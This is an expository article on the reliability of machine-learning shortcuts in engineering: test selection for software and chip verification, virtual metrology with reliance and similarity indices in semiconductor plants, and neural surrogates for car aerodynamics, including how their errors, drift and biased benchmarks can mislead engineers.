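Testing changes one at a time is slow. A team that merges 100 changes a day and fully tests a random 2% needs 150 days to test 300 changes, and about four years to test 3,000. Nightly runs are faster because one clean run on the combined code clears all 100 changes, provided that no change hides another's fault. When a nightly run fails, someone has to find out which change caused the failure.

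Retraining makes the bound harder to keep current because earlier results describe the earlier model. T-Technologies retrains every two weeks, and its largest repositories receive up to 100 commits a day, so each model sees at most 1,400 commits per repository. Even if every nightly run were clean, that would support a bound of only about 0.2% for the current model. Plyusnin and colleagues found that retraining could wait up to six months without much loss, except where developers were adding new modules. A team could therefore keep one version longer and collect better evidence about it.

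The person who judges a failure in a full run should not rely on the selector's score. Jungwirth and colleagues suggest that a test is probably flaky if it fails even though the model rated it irrelevant to the change. This may often be true, but an escape, a real failure that the selector would have missed, looks the same. A team that automatically dismissed such failures would discard the evidence of its model's mistakes.

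### Choosing simulations for a chip

Chip verification teams are also short of computing time. A program can generate random tests much faster than a simulator can run them. Engineers measure progress with a coverage model, a list of situations that the simulation must produce, such as a write arriving when a buffer is full. They reach coverage closure when the tests have covered every item and the circuit has behaved correctly each time.

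Early in a project, almost any random test covers something new, but later few do. If one random test in 10,000 produces a certain situation, a team needs about 30,000 simulations for a 95% chance of seeing it, by the same formula as for escapes. A model could learn from past simulations which tests are likely to cover the missing items, but it has no positive examples for an item that no test has yet covered.

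*Using Neural Networks for Novelty-based Test Selection to Accelerate Functional Coverage Closure* (2022) avoids this problem by selecting tests that differ from those already simulated. One common way to measure the difference is to train a network to compress each past test and reconstruct it. The network reconstructs familiar tests well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error serves as a novelty score:

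novelty(x) = ‖x − reconstruction(x)‖²

Suppose a team generates 100,000 tests but can simulate only 10,000 of them, and ten of the 100,000 produce a rare situation. A random selection would include one of the ten on average. If the novelty score ranks eight of them among the 10,000 most unusual tests, the team sees the situation eight times. But if the ten differ from ordinary tests only in a single configuration bit, the score may rank them all low, and the team would miss the situation.

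Earlier novelty selectors significantly shortened the time to coverage closure, according to the 2022 paper. But companies have been slow to adopt such methods. Bennett and Eder (2025), in *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification*, find that after more than 20 years of research, chip verification still relies heavily on random simulation directed by experts. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of comparing techniques, and call for open datasets and common benchmarks. Until those exist, time saved on one company's design is weak evidence that a method will save time on another's.

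### Reaching coverage without finding the bugs

Faster coverage closure is useful only if the tests still find the bugs. A coverage item such as "an addition with an incoming carry" counts as covered after one such addition. The faulty adder described earlier, which fails only when a carry travels through all 64 columns, would almost certainly pass that test. The coverage list also includes only situations that an engineer thought of.

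The same gap exists in software testing, where Becker and colleagues report that about half of the tests that find simulated bugs at Meta do not increase code coverage. A selector that kept only tests with new coverage would discard that half. The share may be smaller in chip verification, because code coverage is a cruder measure than a list written by chip engineers, but a selector that relies on such a list can discard useful tests in the same way.

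A selector can also reduce the number of bugs that a team finds by luck. If a project needs a million random simulations to reach closure, those simulations exercise many combinations that nobody listed. Although the coverage report looks the same, a selector that reaches closure with half as many simulations removes half of this accidental testing.

A team can measure how many bugs a test selector misses by trying it on a finished project whose bugs are already known. The team runs equal numbers of selected and random tests on the original faulty versions of the design, then counts how many of the known bugs each set finds. On a live project, it can reserve perhaps a tenth of its simulations for tests chosen at random. If these keep finding bugs after the selected tests have stopped finding them, the design isn't ready, even if coverage is high.

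## Estimating wafer measurements from machine data

A wafer, the disc on which a factory makes many chips at once, goes through hundreds of processing steps. After many of these steps, engineers want to know how thick a film is or how wide a line is. Measuring requires costly equipment and delays the wafer, so a plant may measure only one wafer per lot, according to *Semi-Supervised Deep Kernel Active Learning for Material Removal Rate Prediction*. A lot usually contains 25 wafers. Virtual metrology uses a model to estimate the measurements for the other 24 from data the processing machine has already recorded.

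### From sensor readings to a line width

Plasma etching, for example, carves patterns into a wafer with a reactive gas. Sensors record the chamber's temperature, pressure, gas flows and electrical power throughout the step, and a program reduces each recording to a few numbers, such as its mean and maximum. It then converts each number into z, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from its average in the training data. In the simplest kind of model, the estimate is a weighted sum:

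ŷ = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

The training program chooses the weights b so that the estimates are close to the true values on wafers the plant has measured. Neural networks and Gaussian processes do the same job but can also fit curved relationships.

The estimate is ready within seconds. *Global and Local Virtual Metrology Models for a Plasma Etch Process* (Lynn, Ringwood and MacGearailt, 2012), a plant study at Intel, reports that etching took about five minutes per wafer and the measurement arrived several hours later. If the delay were four hours, a chamber would process about 48 more wafers before anyone knew the first one was wrong.

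The memory maker SK hynix has used virtual metrology in thin-film deposition since December 2022. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Introduces AI-Based Semiconductor Measurement Achievements with Gauss Labs* reports that the system had been used on over 50 million wafers by February 2024, or more than one per second. SK hynix first claimed that it had reduced process variability by 21.5% on average, and later reports give about 29%. These are the company's own figures, and SK hynix has invested in Gauss Labs, which supplies the software. According to SK hynix (2026), engineers now also use the estimates to compare machines that do the same job, which was difficult when they measured so few wafers from each.

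### Why the model goes stale

The relationship between sensor readings and wafer measurements changes as a machine ages, because parts wear and residue builds up on chamber walls. National Cheng Kung University's patent *Advanced process control system and method utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index* includes a simulated polishing machine whose removal rate falls by about 30% over the 600 wafers between two maintenance stops. A model trained on the first hundred of those wafers would need to extrapolate for the rest.

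Maintenance changes a machine suddenly rather than gradually. At Intel, Lynn and colleagues found that sensor data from a single chamber formed four separate clusters, and that the data moved from one cluster to another after maintenance. The average etch rate also differed between clusters. A new recipe has a similar effect because it can use pressures or gas flows that the training data doesn't cover.

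Two chambers of the same make can also behave differently. Plants often train a separate model for each chamber or product, but *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) cites evidence that such models often do poorly on other chambers or products. Splitting the data leaves each model with fewer measured wafers to train on. When Lynn and colleagues divided each maintenance cycle into stages and trained one model per stage, accuracy fell as they added stages.

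### Errors before and after a shift

The Intel data covers 18,513 wafers and 18 maintenance cycles over six months in one etch chamber. The plant measured 793 of the wafers, about 4%. Lynn and colleagues tested three kinds of model in three ways. In the first, they trained the models on wafers from the whole period, mixed in among the test wafers. In the second, they used only earlier wafers, as they would in real use. In the third, they used a moving window of recent measurements and retrained the models whenever a new measurement arrived. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the etch rate.

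| Model | Mixed with the test wafers | Earlier wafers only | Moving window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (partial least squares) | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| Neural network | 1.26 | 1.63 | 1.23 |
| Gaussian process | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.14 |

Mixing the wafers overstates a model's accuracy for the same reason that a random split does with layouts. When the neural network had to predict later wafers from earlier ones, its error rose by almost a third, while the linear model's stayed about the same. The moving-window results come from a larger set of wafers, and those models also received the latest measured etch rate as an input, so only part of their advantage is due to retraining. The best of them followed the slow changes in etch rate over more than 11,000 wafers but missed much of the variation from one wafer to the next.

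Researchers at two Korean universities and Samsung report a much larger failure in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They estimated line width after etching on two sets of wafers, 899 in one and 5,798 in the other. They put the wafers in time order, trained on the first quarter, and reserved the last 60% for a final test. Their model, GRAPE, keeps a fixed linear model and adds corrections that it updates after every wafer. The errors below are root-mean-square values, and the paper doesn't give their units.

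| Model | First set, soon after training | First set, last 60% | Second set, soon after training | Second set, last 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, never updated | 0.171 | 1.297 | 1.092 | 1.138 |
| Neural network, never updated | 0.172 | 1.292 | 1.048 | 1.151 |
| GRAPE, updated | 0.165 | 0.210 | 0.766 | 0.796 |

In the first set, the line width jumped during the later period. The linear model's error rose more than sevenfold, which made it less accurate than guessing the later wafers' average for every wafer. GRAPE's error rose by 27%. In the second set, the fixed models already predicted poorly soon after training, and updating helped less. GRAPE explained only about a fifth of the variation among the last wafers, so a plant would have little reason to rely on it there.

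These results also assume that each wafer's true value arrives before the model estimates the next one. If the values arrived several hours late, GRAPE would keep making the same error on every wafer processed in the meantime.

### The reliance index

A plant therefore needs a way to judge an estimate before the measurement is available, or when nobody will measure the wafer. Fan-Tien Cheng (not the Cheng who tested AlphaChip) and his co-authors at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan designed one. *Evaluating Reliance Level of a Virtual Metrology System* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2008) introduced it to the research literature, and a patent, *Method for evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system*, gives the calculations.

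The plant trains two different models on the same measured wafers. The main model might be a neural network and the reference model a linear regression. A program standardises both predictions by subtracting the average measured value ȳ and dividing by the standard deviation σ of the measured values. It then draws a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around each prediction. The reliance index (RI) is the area that the two curves share. If the standardised predictions are a distance d apart, then

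RI = 2 × [1 − Φ(d/2)]

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Identical predictions give an RI of 1. For predictions one standard deviation apart, Φ(0.5) is 0.691, so the RI is 0.62. For predictions two apart, Φ(1) is 0.841 and the RI is 0.32.

The alarm threshold comes from the largest error E that the engineers will accept, as a fraction of the average measurement. It is the overlap of two predictions that differ by exactly that much:

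RI threshold = 2 × [1 − Φ(ȳE / 2σ)]

In the patent's example, E is 3% and the threshold is 0.567, which corresponds to predictions about 1.15 standard deviations apart. A larger gap raises an alarm.

Because the curves always have a width of 1, the index measures only how far apart the two models' predictions are, not how uncertain either model is. An alarm in this example means that the predictions differ by more than 3%, and engineers may find it easier to use that difference directly.

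### The similarity index and the four lights

The scheme also checks the machine data itself. The global similarity index (GSI) is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of readings lies from the training data while allowing for readings that normally move together:

GSI = zᵀ R⁻¹ z / p

Here z lists the standardised readings for the new wafer, R holds the correlations between readings in the training data, and p is the number of readings. (The original patent omits the division by p, but a later patent includes it.) A typical training wafer scores about 1.

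Suppose a chamber has two sensors whose readings have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the GSI is 2.1. If one is two above and the other two below, the GSI is 40, because the training data contains almost no such combination. Separate limits on each sensor would treat the two cases alike.

By default, the scheme sets the alarm limit at two to three times the highest GSI among the training wafers. In the patent's example, the highest GSI was about 5 and the limit was 15. When a wafer exceeds the limit, the program lists its readings by individual similarity index, which is each reading's z. A value far above 3 suggests which part of the machine to inspect.

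The two indices together give one of four lights:

| Light | RI | GSI | Meaning and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above threshold | Below limit | The models agree on familiar data; use the estimate |
| Blue | Above threshold | At or above limit | The models agree on unfamiliar data; examine the most unusual readings before relying on the estimate |
| Yellow | At or below threshold | Below limit | The models disagree on familiar data; check the estimate, though the reference model may be the one at fault |
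| Red | At or below threshold | At or above limit | Reject the estimate and find the readings that deviate most |

The example uses 24 readings per wafer and 100 measured wafers for training. The plant then measured the first wafer in a cassette of 25 and used the result to adjust both models. Of the other 24 wafers, 21 got a green light, one blue and two red. Nobody had physical measurements of those 24 wafers, so the example can't show whether the two rejected estimates were wrong or the 21 accepted ones were right.

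### A green light on a wrong estimate

Like an ensemble of layout predictors, the two models can make similar errors because they learn from the same wafers and receive the same readings. The jump in line width in the study by Choi and colleagues is a likely example. After the jump, the linear model and the neural network both kept predicting values close to the old width, with almost equal errors. Choi and colleagues did not calculate a reliance index, but it would probably have stayed high while both models were badly wrong.

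The similarity index would help only if the cause of the jump showed up in the sensor readings. Lynn and colleagues say the same of their Gaussian process's confidence intervals, which widen when readings are unfamiliar. They suspect that some of the variation they could not predict came from earlier production steps or the incoming material. If wafers arrive with a thicker film than usual and no sensor on the etcher records it, the readings look normal, the models agree and the system shows a green light.

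Slow drift can also stay below the limit. If 24 uncorrelated readings each move by two standard deviations as the chamber ages, the GSI rises from about 1 to about 5. That is far below a limit of 15, but the combined effect on the wafer could be large.

An unusual input can still produce an accurate estimate. The GSI treats all readings alike, whether or not they affect the wafer. If a technician replaces one sensor and the new one reads 19 standard deviations higher, that reading alone raises the GSI to the limit of 15. Such a jump is plausible for a very steady sensor, because its standard deviation is tiny. If the reading has no influence on line width and the model gives it almost no weight, the estimate is as good as before. A plant that stopped using estimates at every such alarm would lose much of the benefit of virtual metrology after each repair.

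The indices therefore work best for choosing which wafers to inspect. A green light is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it shows only that the readings are familiar and that two related models agree.

### Detecting drift from the errors

Physical measurements reveal errors that neither index can detect. Each time a measurement arrives, the plant can subtract the estimate and follow the differences over time. A standard method keeps a running average that gives recent errors more weight:

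new average = λ × latest error + (1 − λ) × old average

Suppose the model's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1 nm, and maintenance adds a constant error of 1.5 nm. With λ = 0.2, the usual alarm limit for the running average is 1 nm, and the average typically crosses it after about five measured wafers. An alarm based on individual errors, with the usual limit of 3 nm, would take about 15 wafers on average.

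If the plant measures one wafer in 25, it processes 125 wafers to get five measurements. At five minutes per wafer, that takes more than ten hours, plus the delay in measuring. A more sensitive alarm would shorten this time but produce more false alarms. After maintenance, when engineers already expect a shift, measuring several wafers in a row makes more sense.

### Updating the model

The simplest way to use a new measurement is to correct the average error. GRAPE does this separately for each machine and chamber, using a running average of the same form as above. A second correction adjusts the weights of the sensor readings most closely linked to past errors. When Choi and colleagues removed the correction for average error, GRAPE's error on the first set of wafers rose from 0.210 to 1.233 in the final period, almost as high as that of a linear model without updates. Most of the loss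 of accuracy had therefore come from a constant offset. A plant can estimate an offset from a handful of wafers but needs many more to train a new model.

Retraining on a moving window can also correct for changes in how the readings relate to the wafer. Lynn and colleagues got their best result with a window of 70 measured wafers. Retraining the Gaussian process took 26 seconds, which is fast enough to do it more often than monthly. But the 70 measurements covered about 1,600 processed wafers, or more than one and a half maintenance cycles, so just after maintenance nearly all the training data described the chamber as it had been before. A shorter window drops the old data sooner but contains fewer examples, and the neural network did badly with small windows in the Intel data.

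Fast updating can also make estimates less reliable. In the Korean study, some of the simpler updating models followed the jump but then fluctuated widely. A model that reacts strongly to each new value will do the same when a measurement is faulty. Before using an updated model, engineers can run it alongside the old one on the next few measured wafers and keep whichever does better.

### Choosing which wafers to measure

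A plant that can take only a few measurements should get as much information from each as possible. *A Comparative Study of Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Methods and Novel Algorithmic Framework* (Han, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a Gaussian process that is updated with each measurement and whose uncertainty is used to choose when to measure again. On public data from a polishing process, this method tracked drift and sudden shifts with fewer measurements. *Gaussian process regression for virtual metrology of microchip quality* (Darwin, Garnett and Djurdjanovic) also derives a selective measuring scheme from a Gaussian process.

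For the Intel chamber, Lynn and colleagues recommend measuring wafers more often when the machine enters a state it has not been in before. One of their four clusters consisted of a single maintenance cycle, and none of the models trained on the other clusters estimated its etch rate accurately. Extra measurements would check the wafers and provide data for a new model.

Choosing which wafers to measure by uncertainty alone is risky, though, because the uncertainty depends on the sensor readings. If the incoming film is too thick and no sensor records it, the uncertainty stays low and the program sends the wafers on without measuring them. The plant should therefore reserve some of its measurements for wafers chosen at random because, as with skipped tests, only a random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the model is wrong.

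### When estimates steer the machine

A wrong estimate does more harm if the plant uses it to set the machine for the next wafer, a practice called run-to-run control. *Machine Learning based CVD Virtual Metrology in Mass Produced Semiconductor Process* (2021) notes that the effectiveness of this control depends directly on the accuracy of the estimates. Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI based Virtual Metrology solution Panoptes VM 2.0* reports that the 29% improvement at SK hynix came from feeding virtual measurements into process control.

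Take a polishing machine that should remove T nanometres from each wafer. The controller assumes that it removes A nanometres per second, plus an offset η that changes slowly. After a wafer polished for u seconds, it updates the offset from the amount removed, y, and sets the next polishing time:

new η = α × (y − A × u) + (1 − α) × old η

next u = (T − new η) / A

The gain α determines how strongly the controller reacts to one wafer. With virtual metrology, the estimate ŷ takes the place of y.

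Suppose a polishing machine should remove 100 nm, removes exactly 2 nm per second, and is correctly set to run for 50 seconds. The model's estimates then become 5 nm too low. With α = 0.35, the value used in National Cheng Kung University's simulation, the controller lengthens the polishing time to correct a shortfall that does not exist. After five wafers, the machine removes 104.4 nm, and it soon settles at 105 nm. By then the model's estimate is 100 nm, so the control screen shows the process on target even though every wafer loses 5 nm too much. If the controller had ignored the estimates, the machine would have kept removing 100 nm. Kao, Cheng and colleagues warn in *Run-to-run control utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index* that using an unreliable estimate may be worse than having no virtual metrology.

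When the plant physically measures a wafer, it has to use the result to correct the model as well as send it to the controller. If only the controller receives the measured value of 105 nm, the error falls to 3.25 nm on the next wafer, but the biased estimates that follow bring it back to 4.8 nm within five more wafers.

The university's patent uses the two indices to limit such damage. If either one raises an alarm, the controller ignores the estimate and leaves the offset unchanged. Otherwise it multiplies the gain by the reliance index (RI), so an estimate with an RI of 0.8 gets a gain of 0.28 instead of 0.35. In a simulation of 600 wafers, repeated five times, a controller that used every estimate at full gain did worst of the five versions tested. The best version with indices did about as well as one that measured every wafer. But the simulation included extra disturbances large enough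 to set off the alarms. It didn't test a bias that both models share, where the RI stays close to 1 and the controller keeps using the wrong estimates at nearly full gain.

The winning version switches to multiplying the gain by 1 − RI starting 25 wafers after a change to the machine, because a stable process needs only small corrections. An estimate with an RI of 0.75 then gets two and a half times as much weight as one with an RI of 0.9, although it is less reliable. A small fixed gain would keep the corrections small without this effect. Another option is to set the gain from the uncertainty of a Gaussian process. *Gaussian Process Regression for Virtual Metrology-enabled Run-to-Run Control in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that, in a polishing case study, this gave better control than ignoring reliability.

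A plant can also limit how far the controller may move a setting on estimates alone. If the polishing time could change by at most one second between physical measurements, the biased model in the example could cause at most 2 nm of error before the next measurement. The limit would also slow the response to real drift, so engineers would have to base it on the fastest drift they have seen on that machine.

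Control also changes the data for the next round of training. As a polishing pad wears, a good controller lengthens the polishing time to keep the amount removed constant. The records then contain short and long polishing times with the same result, and unless another input records the wear, a model trained on them may learn that polishing time makes no difference. Its estimates will look accurate as long as the controller works well. After a pad change, when the controller is still using the long polishing time for a worn pad, the machine will remove too much material, but the model will still estimate a normal amount.

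## Neural networks in place of flow simulation

Virtual metrology replaces a measurement with an estimate. Car and aircraft makers similarly replace airflow simulations, which can take most of a day for a single shape, with a faster learned model called a surrogate. They train the surrogate on simulations they have already run, and it then predicts the drag or surface pressure of a new shape in seconds or minutes.

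### From a body shape to a drag figure

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) divides the air around a car into millions of small cells and solves the equations of fluid motion across them. This gives the pressure and friction at each point on the car's surface, which a program adds up to find the drag force:

F = Σ Aᵢ (pᵢ fᵢ + sᵢ)

For each small surface panel i, A is the area, p is the pressure and s is the friction in the direction of the wind. The factor f ranges from 1 for a panel facing straight ahead to −1 for one facing straight back. The drag coefficient is the drag force F divided by ½ × air density × speed² × frontal area.

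Engineers express small differences in the drag coefficient as drag counts, where one count is usually 0.001 for cars and 0.0001 for aircraft. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) cites an estimate by Mercedes-Benz that a difference of ten counts changes an electric car's long-distance range by about 2.5%.

Some surrogates predict the pressure at every point, and a program then computes the drag with the formula above. Others predict only the coefficient. *Benchmarking Convolutional Neural Network and Graph Neural Network based Surrogate Models* (Jacob, Mrosek and colleagues, 2025) tests one of the second kind, which Volkswagen built, on the company's own cars. A program places each car in a box of 128 × 32 × 32 cells and records the distance from each cell to the nearest point on the car's surface, with a sign showing whether the cell is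 inside or outside the car. A convolutional network, trained to match the drag from CFD, turns these distances into a single number. If the box is about five metres long, each cell covers about four centimetres of the car's length, which may be one reason the network has trouble with fine details.

### Volkswagen's and GM's own cars

Volkswagen's aerodynamicists had run 343 simulations during ordinary development work on five car projects. Each simulation took about 20 hours on 960 processor cores. Jacob and colleagues trained on 274 of them and tested on the other 69, comparing their network with a commercial tool based on a graph network. The average error was 2.3 counts for Volkswagen's network and 3.8 for the commercial tool, but the worst errors exceeded 16 counts for both. Each prediction took less than two minutes.

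Each test car was a modification of one of 32 baseline cars, all of which were in the training data, so the test covers changes to familiar cars but not entirely new designs. Accuracy also seems to depend on the number of past simulations. Volkswagen's network had an average error of 1.9 counts on the project with 179 training simulations and 4.8 on a project with 25, although it did as well on another project with only 45 as it did on the largest.

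General Motors (GM) built its own "virtual wind tunnel", a model that predicts the drag of a designer's surface. According to GM (2026), a prediction takes less than a minute, where a full cycle between designers and engineers used to take about two weeks. GM trained the model on CFD runs made specifically for the purpose. A 2026 paper from the engineering society SAE, *Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogate Modeling using NVIDIA PhysicsNeMo on Mid-Sized SUV GM Dataset*, mentions 102 shape variants for a similar surrogate. Neither account gives the virtual wind tunnel's error in drag counts.

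Both companies follow the surrogate's predictions with slower checks. Jacob and colleagues see surrogates as a step before simulation, not a replacement for it, and expect engineers to confirm the most promising shapes with CFD. At GM, a promising design still gets the full CFD analysis, then perhaps a scale clay model, and finally a test in a physical wind tunnel, according to Fast Company's *AI is eliminating one of the biggest bottlenecks of car design*.

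### Body types the model has not seen

The public DrivAer datasets, based on a standard research car, allow harder tests. The largest, DrivAerNet++, has more than 8,000 simulated cars of three types. Fastbacks have a roof that slopes to the tail, notchbacks have a separate boot, and estatebacks are station wagons. Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *CarBench*, trained surrogates on one or two types and tested them on the rest. Their main score is the relative error of the pressure:

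relative error = ‖predicted − true‖ / ‖true‖

A perfect prediction scores 0, and a model that predicts zero everywhere scores 1. The results below are for Transolver, a widely used network.

| Training cars | Test cars | Relative pressure error |
|---|---|---|
| All three types | All three types | 0.150 |
| Estatebacks and fastbacks | Notchbacks | 0.173 |
| Fastbacks and notchbacks | Estatebacks | 0.239 |
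| Estatebacks and notchbacks | Fastbacks | 0.489 |

The error on an unseen car type ranges from slightly higher than normal to more than three times as high. Fastbacks may be the hardest to predict because their airflow differs most, but the model trained without them also had the least data, with 2,231 cars compared to about 5,400 for each of the other two models in the table. Elrefaie and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the two causes.

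All of these cars went through the same simulation at the same air speed. A company may also change its solver, or buy a surrogate that someone else trained. Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, studied this harder case at Siemens. They took surrogates trained on 436 cars from DrivAerML, a smaller and more detailed dataset, and tested them on four other datasets made with different solvers and air speeds. On 48 held-out DrivAerML cars, Transolver's pressure error was 0.042. The table shows its error on other datasets, before and after training on ten simulations from each.

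| New dataset | No new simulations | Trained further on ten | Trained from scratch on the same ten | Error on DrivAerML cars after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerNet++ (road cars) | 1.020 | 0.197 | 0.215 | 0.350 |
| SHIFT-SUV (quarter-scale SUVs) | 0.733 | 0.097 | 0.103 | 0.414 |
| AhmedML (simple blocks) | 1.041 | 0.165 | 0.136 | 0.272 |
| WindsorML (square-backed blocks) | 0.794 | 0.255 | 0.427 | 0.333 |

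On DrivAerNet++, the unadapted model did slightly worse than predicting zero pressure everywhere. Shape alone probably doesn't explain this. By Nerrise and colleagues' distance measure, the DrivAerNet++ cars are almost as close to the training cars as the held-out DrivAerML cars are (0.020 against 0.018 body lengths). However, the measure compares random samples of 1,024 surface points, and by a rough calculation two such samples from the same car would also be about 0.02 body lengths apart. It can distinguish a car from a block but probably not a fastback from a notchback, so it is too coarse for an in-house team to use when deciding whether a new car is similar enough to the training cars.

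Training on ten new simulations removes most of the error, but starting from the old model often helps little. Across five surrogates and two measures, further training of the old model beat training from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons. It also made the model much worse on the cars it was first trained on. Mixing old simulations into the new training data largely prevents this. With the version of this method that Nerrise and colleagues propose, Transolver's error on DrivAerML cars rose only to 0.096 after it was trained on DrivAerNet++, and its error on the new cars stayed at 0.197.

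A surrogate can predict pressure accurately and still get drag wrong. For one surrogate, DoMINO, further training on SUVs gave lower pressure and friction errors than training from scratch, but almost three times the drag error. Drag is a sum over the whole surface, so many small errors in the same direction can add up to more than larger errors in opposite directions, which can cancel.

### Whether the better design still ranks higher

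A designer choosing between two rooflines can tolerate an error that affects both equally. On Volkswagen's cars, both surrogates correctly predicted whether a modification raised or lowered drag about 77% of the time (about 53 of the 69 test cars). With so few cars, the true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 85%. If most of the modifications lowered drag, a model that always predicted a reduction would also score well above 50%.

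Both surrogates tracked the differences between baseline cars well but struggled with changes to a single car. The overall correlation obscures this weakness, which matters because an aerodynamicist working on one car needs to rank those changes.

Other studies are more encouraging. *HGPTrans* (2026) tested a surrogate on real sedans and SUVs after pre-training on DrivAerNet++. It concludes that comparisons within each category are good enough for early screening, but engineers should interpret the absolute drag values with care. IBM (2026) reports that a surrogate built with the racing car maker Dallara identified the same best design for a rear diffuser (part of the underfloor) as CFD did, in about ten seconds rather than a few hours. This is the companies' own account of one small comparison. Malossi (2026), in *Faster by Design*, also judges the IBM and Dallara work accurate enough for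 early-stage design.

There is less evidence on whether surrogates still rank designs correctly for an unfamiliar type of car. *CarBench* doesn't test drag, and Nerrise and colleagues measure average drag error rather than the order of the designs. A team can check the order by simulating 20 or 30 variants of a new car and calculating the rank correlation between the simulated drag and the surrogate's predictions. *MSPT* (2025) recommends rank correlation because it shows how easily engineers could use the predictions to find good designs.

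### Speed records against slow solvers

Surrogates are worth these errors only if they save enough time. McGreivy and Hakim examined how researchers had measured the savings in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, a 2024 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They tried to find every article that used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluid flow and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. They left out physics-informed neural networks, which learn by trying to satisfy the equations themselves, because these were already known to be slower than standard solvers at such problems.

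They found 82 articles, of which 76 claimed to beat the standard method. For each of the 76, they asked whether the comparison followed two rules:

- Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver also gets much faster if it may be less accurate.
- Compare with an efficient solver for the problem in question.

Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two more probably did, and 14 seemed fair. McGreivy and Hakim gave articles the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure, so the true share could be higher. They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. In nine cases, the stronger solver was at least 100 times faster than the one in the original article, and in seven it beat the learned method.

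Only four of the 82 articles reported that machine learning did worse. McGreivy and Hakim consider this a sign of selective reporting, in which researchers leave failed attempts unpublished or present only the measures on which their method does better. The count alone can't prove this, since researchers may also drop bad ideas early, but a 93% success rate would be remarkable for any new technique.

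The ten repeated comparisons were mostly on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so their results don't apply directly to airflow around a whole car, but the rules for a fair comparison still do. Volkswagen's surrogates are at least 600 times faster than its 20-hour simulation, but less accurate. A fair comparison would use a coarser simulation that is also wrong by two or three counts. That simulation might take an hour, which would cut the surrogates' speed advantage to about 30 times, although a designer waiting for a result would still prefer two minutes to an hour.

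Generating the training data also takes computing time. Volkswagen's 274 training simulations took about 5.3 million core-hours, but the company had already run them for other reasons, so the surrogate project added nothing to that total. A company that runs simulations specifically for training, as GM did, recovers the computing time only once the surrogate has replaced at least as many simulations.

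### The best of a hundred equal designs

Suppose a team uses a surrogate to compare 100 designs that in truth all have the same drag. The surrogate's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 counts. Some designs will look better than they are and others worse. When the team picks the design with the lowest predicted drag, it picks the one with the most flattering error. On average, the most extreme of 100 draws from a bell curve lies 2.51 standard deviations from the mean, so

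apparent gain = 2.51 × 2 ≈ 5 counts

The selected design appears to have 5 counts less drag than the others, but its actual drag is no lower. Five counts is a difference in drag coefficient of 0.0005 for an aircraft and 0.005 for a car. For the car, the predicted reduction would add more than 1% to its range, but the customer won't get that gain.

Even if the surrogate has no bias and its average error on a test set matches the advertised figure, choosing the design with the lowest prediction creates a bias. Testing more designs increases this bias, to about 6.5 counts for 1,000 designs and 7.7 for 10,000. Fast Company reports that Jaguar Land Rover runs hundreds or even thousands of AI predictions a day.

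Real designs differ, which makes the choice worthwhile. If their true drag also follows a bell curve with standard deviation t, and the surrogate's error has standard deviation σ, the real share of the winner's apparent gain is t² / (t² + σ²). For 100 designs and σ = 2 counts:

| True spread t (counts) | Apparent gain | Real gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
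| 2 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 2.2 |

A surrogate is therefore most useful early in a project, when the candidate designs differ widely. Late in the project, when engineers are refining details that change drag by about one count, most of the gain it predicts is error.

Optimisation software can make the problem worse than the table suggests, because it changes the shape step by step to lower the predicted drag instead of choosing from a fixed list. Some steps reduce real drag, but others only exploit the surrogate's errors, as small cell moves did in the search against congestion predictors. The steps also lead to shapes less like those in the training data, where the surrogate's errors are larger.

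Uncertainty estimates help only partly. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) compares a surrogate's uncertainty with its actual error, and an optimiser can use that uncertainty to avoid shapes with doubtful predictions. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) applies conformal intervals to car surrogates. But 90% coverage across all designs doesn't hold for the designs an optimiser picks as best. In the example with 100 equal designs, a 90% interval extends 3.3 counts either side of the prediction, and the true drag of the design picked as best falls inside it less than 1% of the time.

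### What the flow equations can check

A predicted flow should obey the laws that the simulation solves. For air at road speeds, one law is that as much air must leave any small volume as enters it:

∇ · u = 0

where u is the air's velocity. A program can evaluate the left side on the surrogate's prediction, and whatever differs from zero is the residual. If 10 litres of air a second enter a cell and 9.7 leave, the prediction has lost 3% of the air. A second equation does the same for momentum. Neither check requires a simulation, so a team can apply them to every prediction and send those with large residuals to CFD.

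Small residuals in the flow equations are much weaker evidence that a predicted flow is correct. Air that moves at constant speed and pressure through the whole simulated region, as if no car were there, satisfies the equations exactly, so the team must also check that the air stops at the car's surface. Even a flow that passes both checks can have the wrong drag, because most simulations approximate the small eddies with a turbulence model. Two such models can predict that the air separates from the rear window at different places, which changes the drag, even though each solution satisfies its own model's equations.

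Engineers also can't convert residuals into an error in drag counts. A large residual in a corner of the simulated volume may be harmless, while a small one spread along the roof may shift the drag by several counts. If developers trained the surrogate to keep its residuals low, a low residual is hardly independent evidence of accuracy. And a surrogate like Volkswagen's, which outputs only the drag coefficient, gives engineers no flow field to check.

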